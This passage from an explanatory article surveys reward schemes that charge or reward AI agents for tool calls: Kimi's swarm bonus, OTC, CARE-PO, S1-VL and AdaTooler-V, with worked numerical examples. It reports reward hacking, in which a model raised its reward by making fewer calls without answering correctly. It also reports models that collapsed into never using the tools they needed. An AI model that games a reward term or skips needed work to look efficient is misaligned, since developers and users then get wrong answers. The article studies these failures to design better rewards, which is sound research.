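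SwarmBench did not include a version of K2.5 trained without the launching bonus, so its results can't establish whether the bonus caused K2.5's high parallelism rate. Qwen3.5, a model from another company, also had a much higher rate than most of the other models. Gao and colleagues suggest that both models respond more readily to prompts that encourage parallel work.

### Did later Kimi models keep the reward?

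Moonshot released K2.6 in April 2026 and raised the maximum number of sub-agents from 100 to 300. Its help page for K2.6 still describes the three-part reward, in which the weights on parallel work and completed subtasks fall later in training. A later page, Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*, says the newer Kimi K3 now runs the system. The page lists the same three parts and the critical-steps measure but does not mention reducing the weights.

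The later page is weak evidence of how Moonshot trained K3, because some of its contents are clearly older. Both help pages say that sub-agents raised accuracy on BrowseComp from 15.9 to 33.3 per cent. These figures are far below K2.5's, and Moonshot AI's July announcement of the new model, *Kimi K3* (2026), reports a score of 91.2 on the same test. The company seems to have reused the description of an earlier experiment without updating it.

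The K3 announcement does not discuss the swarm reward. The abstract of the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), mentions reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks but no bonus for sub-agents. The list of training methods in Tim Rots's independent implementation of *Kimi K3* does not include such a bonus either. An abstract or a list could easily omit one term of a reward, so Moonshot may have kept the bonus, changed it or found that K3 no longer needed it.

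## Charging for tool calls: less waste and the risk of avoidance

Once Moonshot's bonuses reached zero, a useless sub-agent neither raised nor lowered the orchestrator's reward. A developer can also deduct reward for each action, so that a right answer after two searches scores higher than the same answer after ten. The model may then stop using a tool it needs, much as the medical students paid a flat sum per patient gave too little treatment.

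The effect of a charge for tool calls depends largely on how it enters the score. Suppose a correct answer adds 1 and each call subtracts 0.1. On a question the model always gets wrong, a rollout with no calls scores 0 and one with five calls scores −0.5. Training then discourages calls on the questions where the model most needs to learn to use them. If the developer instead multiplies the outcome reward by a factor that shrinks with each call, both rollouts score 0, and the charge has no effect until the model starts getting the question right.

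### OTC: right answers with fewer calls

*Acting Less is Reasoning More* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called OTC, for "optimal tool calls", that multiplies the outcome reward by an efficiency score. When the researchers tried adding the two instead, the model raised its total reward by making fewer calls without answering correctly.

OTC's simpler version multiplies the outcome reward by

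cos(mπ / (2m + c)),

where m is the number of calls and c is a constant that they set to the maximum number of calls. With c = 4, a right answer earns 1 with no calls, 0.87 with one, 0.71 with two and 0.50 with four.

The version for GRPO compares each rollout's number of calls with n, the fewest calls in any correct rollout on the same question so far. If n is above zero, the factor for a rollout with m calls simplifies to sin(mπ / (m + n)), which is 1 when m equals n. With n = 2, a right answer earns 1 after two calls, 0.87 after four and 0.59 after eight. If any correct rollout makes no calls, n becomes zero and the cosine formula applies. Since n can fall but never rise, after one lucky guess from memory, every later correct answer to that question that uses search earns less than 1.

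The experiments compared OTC with training on the outcome reward alone, using both GRPO and PPO, an older algorithm that does not score rollouts against a group. The table gives results on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge.

| Model and algorithm | Searches, outcome reward only | Searches, OTC | Accuracy, outcome reward only | Accuracy, OTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, PPO | 1.74 | 1.01 | 40.3% | 35.5% |
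| 3 billion parameters, GRPO | 1.43 | 1.01 | 40.4% | 44.4% |
| 7 billion parameters, PPO | 3.28 | 1.04 | 44.9% | 44.6% |
| 7 billion parameters, GRPO | 1.70 | 0.99 | 39.9% | 44.4% |

The largest reduction in searches, 68 per cent, came with almost no loss of accuracy. The smaller model trained with PPO lost nearly five points of accuracy. Both GRPO models became more accurate, perhaps partly because OTC delayed a collapse that tended to occur during GRPO training in these experiments. Part of the reduction in searches may come from the prompt, which Wang, Qian and colleagues changed to tell the model to search only when necessary.

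All four OTC models averaged almost exactly one search per question. The aim was to find the right number of searches for each question, but these averages would also fit a model that had learned to search once every time. On another dataset, TriviaQA, the larger GRPO model was more selective, averaging 0.43 searches per question.

On competition mathematics, where the tool runs code and the prompt did not change, OTC cut calls by 41 to 67 per cent. Accuracy stayed the same in one of four comparisons and fell by about 3.3 points in the others. *AdaTIR* (2026), which proposes a penalty adjusted to difficulty, criticizes OTC for a 14.2 per cent drop in accuracy. That figure matches a fall from 23.3 to 20.0 per cent on a contest with 30 problems, a difference of one problem. *AdaTIR*'s own gain of 6.6 points, with 44.4 per cent fewer calls, amounts to two problems.

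### Correct answers per call

Wang, Qian and colleagues also propose a measure called tool productivity, the number of correct answers divided by the total number of tool calls. If a model answers 45 of 100 questions correctly using 100 searches, its productivity is 0.45.

The measure favours models that avoid tool calls. A model that used search on only ten of those questions and got 27 right would score 2.7, six times as much. If it made no calls and got at least one answer right, the ratio would be infinite. In the experiment with the smaller model and PPO, productivity rose by 51 per cent while accuracy fell from 40.3 to 35.5 per cent. The ratio is useful only alongside accuracy and would make a poor reward.

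### A later test of OTC

In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) reimplemented OTC on newer Qwen models with tools for web search, page retrieval, code and file reading. The 27-billion-parameter model's tool calls fell to 0.01 per rollout after step 300. In a longer run, it again stopped calling tools, and its success rate on the training tasks also fell, so it had not stopped simply because it no longer needed the tools.

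The models with 4 and 9 billion parameters did not collapse. Wang, Qian and colleagues had expected OTC to work better as models grew, because the savings in their tests were larger for larger models. Ye and colleagues' result casts doubt on that expectation, but they also trained the largest model at a higher learning rate, so its size may not have caused the collapse. GRPO could have contributed, because it magnifies a small charge, like a small bonus, on questions that the model always gets right. There are more such questions for a stronger model. Once the model makes no calls on any question, GRPO has no rollout with a call to reinforce.

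A model can avoid tools too much without collapsing. These are the results for the smallest model.

| Test | Accuracy before training | Calls before training | Accuracy with OTC | Calls with OTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (long tasks with several tools) | 27.5% | 8.27 | 28.1% | 4.14 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 66.0% | 3.09 | 52.0% | 1.51 |
| HotpotQA | 45.2% | 2.89 | 30.6% | 0.77 |
| MuSiQue | 21.4% | 6.22 | 15.6% | 1.11 |

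On GAIA, half of the calls could be cut without hurting performance. On the other three tests, most questions need two or more linked facts, and the model skipped searches it needed. OTC is a rival to Ye and colleagues' own method, but their version of it did well enough on GAIA that a careless reimplementation seems unlikely.

Their alternative sets a budget for each training question. Before training begins, another model studies a successful rollout, removes the unnecessary steps and counts those that remain. It also lists the evidence that an answer needs. The cost of a new rollout is then

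calls / budget + share of the evidence not found,

with exact repeats counting twice. Suppose the budget is four calls. At the default setting, a right answer that finds all the evidence in two calls earns 1.23, and one that takes eight calls earns 0.62. A right answer from memory earns 1, the same as one that uses the whole budget, because the missing evidence counts as a full budget's worth of calls. Ye and colleagues also add the original successful rollout to each group, so the algorithm always sees at least one example that used tools.

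None of their three models collapsed. On GAIA, the largest made 5.20 calls at its more economical setting, down from 10.66 before training, and its accuracy rose from 51.3 to 57.4 per cent. But the middle-sized model cut too many calls on the linked-fact questions. Its accuracy on 2WikiMultihopQA fell from 75.8 to 63.2 per cent at the economical setting and to 70.4 at the more generous one. Another model reviewed the calls eliminated on GAIA at the economical setting and classed 21 per cent of them as necessary.

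### S1-VL: avoidance even though the first call was free

ScienceOne AI's *S1-VL* (2026) describes a model that answers scientific questions about images and can write code to crop or enhance them. The first reward for this stage of training was

0.5 × accuracy + 0.3 × consistency + 0.2 × efficiency.

The efficiency score was 1 for zero or one tool call and declined from the second call onwards. The model learned never to use a tool.

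ScienceOne AI blames the model's avoidance of tools on the efficiency term, which gave a full score to rollouts without a call. But rollouts with one call got the same score, so this term alone gave the model no reason to avoid the first call. The consistency term gave it one. Half of that term scored whether the reasoning led to the answer, and the other half scored whether the last crop showed enough to answer the question. A rollout without a crop skipped the second check, while one with a bad crop could lose 0.15. Answering directly was also more reliable early in training. The same was true in *ToolVision*, where the model stopped using its tools even without an efficiency term.

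The revised reward gives an efficiency score of 0 for no calls and 1 for one call. The score then falls with each further call, reaching 0 at the limit of eight. The revision also cuts the weight on this score from 0.2 to 0.1 and adds a bonus of 0.1 for using a tool at least once. Together, the weighted score and the bonus add 0.20 to the reward for one call, about 0.16 for four, 0.10 for eight and nothing for no calls.

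According to ScienceOne AI, the model no longer abandoned its tools, and training became more stable. The evidence is a set of reward curves, without counts of tool calls under either version of the reward, so we don't know how often the model used its tools afterwards. This stage of training raised accuracy on HR-Bench 4K from 86.4 to 91.4 per cent, but there is no comparison with a model trained on the first reward.

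*S1-VL* criticizes DeepEyes for encouraging tool use on every question, but its own reward does the same. When an answer gets the full consistency score, a correct answer earns 1.0 after one call and 0.8 without any. If wrong answers earn nothing, as the paper's text specifies, a call raises the model's expected reward even when it lowers accuracy from 80 to 65 per cent (0.65 with the call, 0.64 without).

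The training examples may have done more to teach restraint. In an earlier stage, ScienceOne AI removed image operations from examples where they had contributed little, and kept the reasoning in words. Without this step, the model called tools on questions that didn't need them, and its accuracy on a medical test fell from 58.4 to 51.4 per cent.

A model may make few tool calls because it judges well when to use the tool or because it avoids the tool. *OpenThinkIMG* (2025) reports that tool calls fell from about 0.63 to between 0.10 and 0.12 per question during training, and attributes the drop to the model becoming selective. However, *S1-VL*'s count, which fell to zero, would have declined in much the same way. To tell selectivity from avoidance, a developer has to check accuracy on questions that need the tool.

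### Charging less on hard questions

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, warn that strong penalties early in training may teach a model to avoid tools before it learns when they help. They offer this as an argument against OTC, which they did not test. Their own method penalizes tool calls mainly on questions the model already answers well.

For each question, they generate 16 rollouts and disable the tools in at least two of them. These show whether the model could have managed alone. Let d be the share of all 16 that are wrong, c the number of calls in a rollout, and c₀ the fewest calls in any correct one. They multiply the rollout's reward by

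d + (1 − d) × e^(−β(c − c₀)),

where β sets the strength of the charge, normally 1.

If at least one of the 16 rollouts without tools is correct, c₀ is zero. When 14 are correct, d is 0.125 and a correct answer after one call gets a reward of 0.45. When only two are correct, d is 0.875 and the reward is 0.92. If none is correct and the successful rollout with the fewest calls used one, c₀ is 1 and the first call doesn't reduce the reward. Mao and colleagues also tested their model without tools, but only before training, whereas Chen and colleagues repeat the test throughout training, so the charge changes as the model improves.

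The researchers trained models with three, seven and eight billion parameters to search and run code, and compared them on nine tests with models trained using ordinary GRPO. Average scores were 7 to 10 per cent higher, and the models made 18 to 25 per cent fewer tool calls.

For the seven-billion-parameter model, the entire reduction in calls came from search. On four tests that require linking facts, it made 2.08 calls per question instead of 2.87, and its average score rose from 46.8 to 51.6. On five mathematics tests, its average number of calls rose slightly, from 0.96 to 0.99. The model had hardly learned to skip unnecessary calls on the sort of question that motivated the paper. It still made 1.01 calls per problem on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The original model solved 90.2 per cent of these problems without tools, and the trained model solved 92.0 per cent with tools.

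Removing the charge raised tool calls on HotpotQA from 1.99 to 3.49 and lowered the score from 54.1 to 51.2. Removing the warm-up on worked examples had a much larger effect, lowering the score to 32.7.

The experiments only indirectly support the warning about early penalties. Accuracy was similar for different values of β during the first 25 steps or so, when the model got many questions wrong and so the formula kept the charge small. Very strong charges lowered accuracy later. To test the warning directly, Chen and colleagues would have had to apply a strong charge from the start without adjusting it for difficulty.

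Another way to protect early learning is to introduce the charge late. *Act Wisely* (Yan, 2026) describes separate objectives for accuracy and efficiency, so that the model first learns to solve the tasks and then to rely less on tools. The charge grows in importance as the model improves, which is the reverse of annealing. The resulting model made far fewer tool calls and became more accurate.

### AdaTooler-V: paying according to measured benefit

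*AdaTooler-V* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses either a bonus or a charge, depending on whether tools help with the question. Before training, a model with 72 billion parameters attempted each question about an image or video eight times with tools and eight times without. The benefit of tools, ΔS, is the model's accuracy with them minus its accuracy without them. If it succeeded seven times with tools and three times without, ΔS is 0.5.

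They then trained a seven-billion-parameter model with the reward

base reward + 0.6 × ΔS × e^(−2((n − N)/N)²),

where n is the number of calls and N the maximum. If ΔS is positive, the second term is a bonus that rises with every call up to the limit. If ΔS is negative, it is a charge that rises in the same way.

The bonus depends on whether tools help, but not on how many calls are enough. If ΔS is 0.6 and N is 5, one call earns a bonus of 0.10 and five calls earn 0.36, even if the first call returned all the information needed. On questions where tools help, the bonus is therefore a piece rate with a cap. It also does not depend on the answer, so a wrong answer with five calls earns the same bonus as a correct one.

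The estimate of benefit, ΔS, is noisy. If a question has a 50 per cent chance of success with or without the tool, the measured difference between two sets of eight attempts has a standard deviation of 0.25. ΔS is also measured on a larger model than the one being trained. The large model may read a small sign in a photograph that the small model can read only after zooming, so ΔS can understate the tool's value to the small model. On the other hand, the large model's results can show that a tool is worth learning before the small model can benefit from it, though this advantage fades during training because ΔS stays fixed while the small model improves.

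After the same warm-up, the model averaged 69.9 per cent accuracy on four tests with this reward, compared with 67.6 per cent with ordinary GRPO. The largest gain was on a test of spatial reasoning in videos, from 42.3 to 46.7 per cent. The model's responses quickly became shorter during training, and Wang, Feng and colleagues infer from this that needless tool use fell, but they do not report how many calls the model made.

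### Charges, caps and benefit-based rewards compared

A numerical example shows where each approach goes wrong. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, each search really costs the developer 0.03, and a skilled model faces three questions:

- a familiar fact, which it gets right 95 per cent of the time with or without searching
- the year a minor bridge opened, which it gets right 20 per cent of the time from memory and 80 per cent after one search
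- a question that links three facts, where its accuracy is 10, 20, 40 and 90 per cent after zero, one, two and three searches.

Further searches add nothing. The benefit-based bonus in the table uses *AdaTooler-V*'s formula with a maximum of five calls.

| | Familiar fact | Minor bridge | Three linked facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best number of searches | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Fixed charge of 0.03 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
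| Fixed charge of 0.30 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cap of two, no charge | 0 to 2 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Benefit-based bonus | 0 to 5 | 5 | 5 |

If a fixed charge equals the real cost of a call, it leads to the right number of calls on every question. It doesn't have to vary with difficulty, because searches on a hard question bring in more reward by improving accuracy. At 0.30 per search, however, the three searches for the linked facts incur charges of 0.90. That equals the average reward they earn, so the model does better by guessing.

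The cap allows too many searches on the easy question and too few on the hard one, and it doesn't penalise needless searches below the limit. Chen and colleagues note that a cap can also cut off a rollout that was going well, which makes it harder for the algorithm to identify good actions. A high cap avoids this but does little to prevent waste. Before training, Ye and colleagues' middle-sized model reached the limit of 20 calls on 15.6 per cent of GAIA rollouts. It got nearly all of these rollouts wrong, and they accounted for more than a third of its calls.

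The benefit-based bonus never produces too few searches in this example, but it produces too many on both questions where searching helps. On the familiar fact, the measured benefit is zero, so nothing discourages a needless search.

The results change for a model that is still learning. Suppose it searches so badly that a search raises its accuracy on the bridge question only from 20 to 22 per cent. With the charge of 0.03, searching scores 0.19 and guessing scores 0.20. The charge that suits a skilled model would teach this one to stop searching, so it would never learn to search well.

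Combining the two rewards solves both problems in this example. The developer gives the bonus once, for using the tool at all, and sets it at 0.6 times the benefit to a skilled model. Each search still subtracts 0.03. On the bridge question, the bonus is 0.36, so the beginner scores 0.55 with one search and 0.20 with none, and a second search lowers its score by 0.03. The skilled model makes zero, one and three searches on the three questions, as it should. Mao and colleagues' reward for *ToolVision* came close to this. The developer still has to update the estimates, because the old bonus would keep adding 0.36 for a search even after the model can give the bridge's opening date without one.
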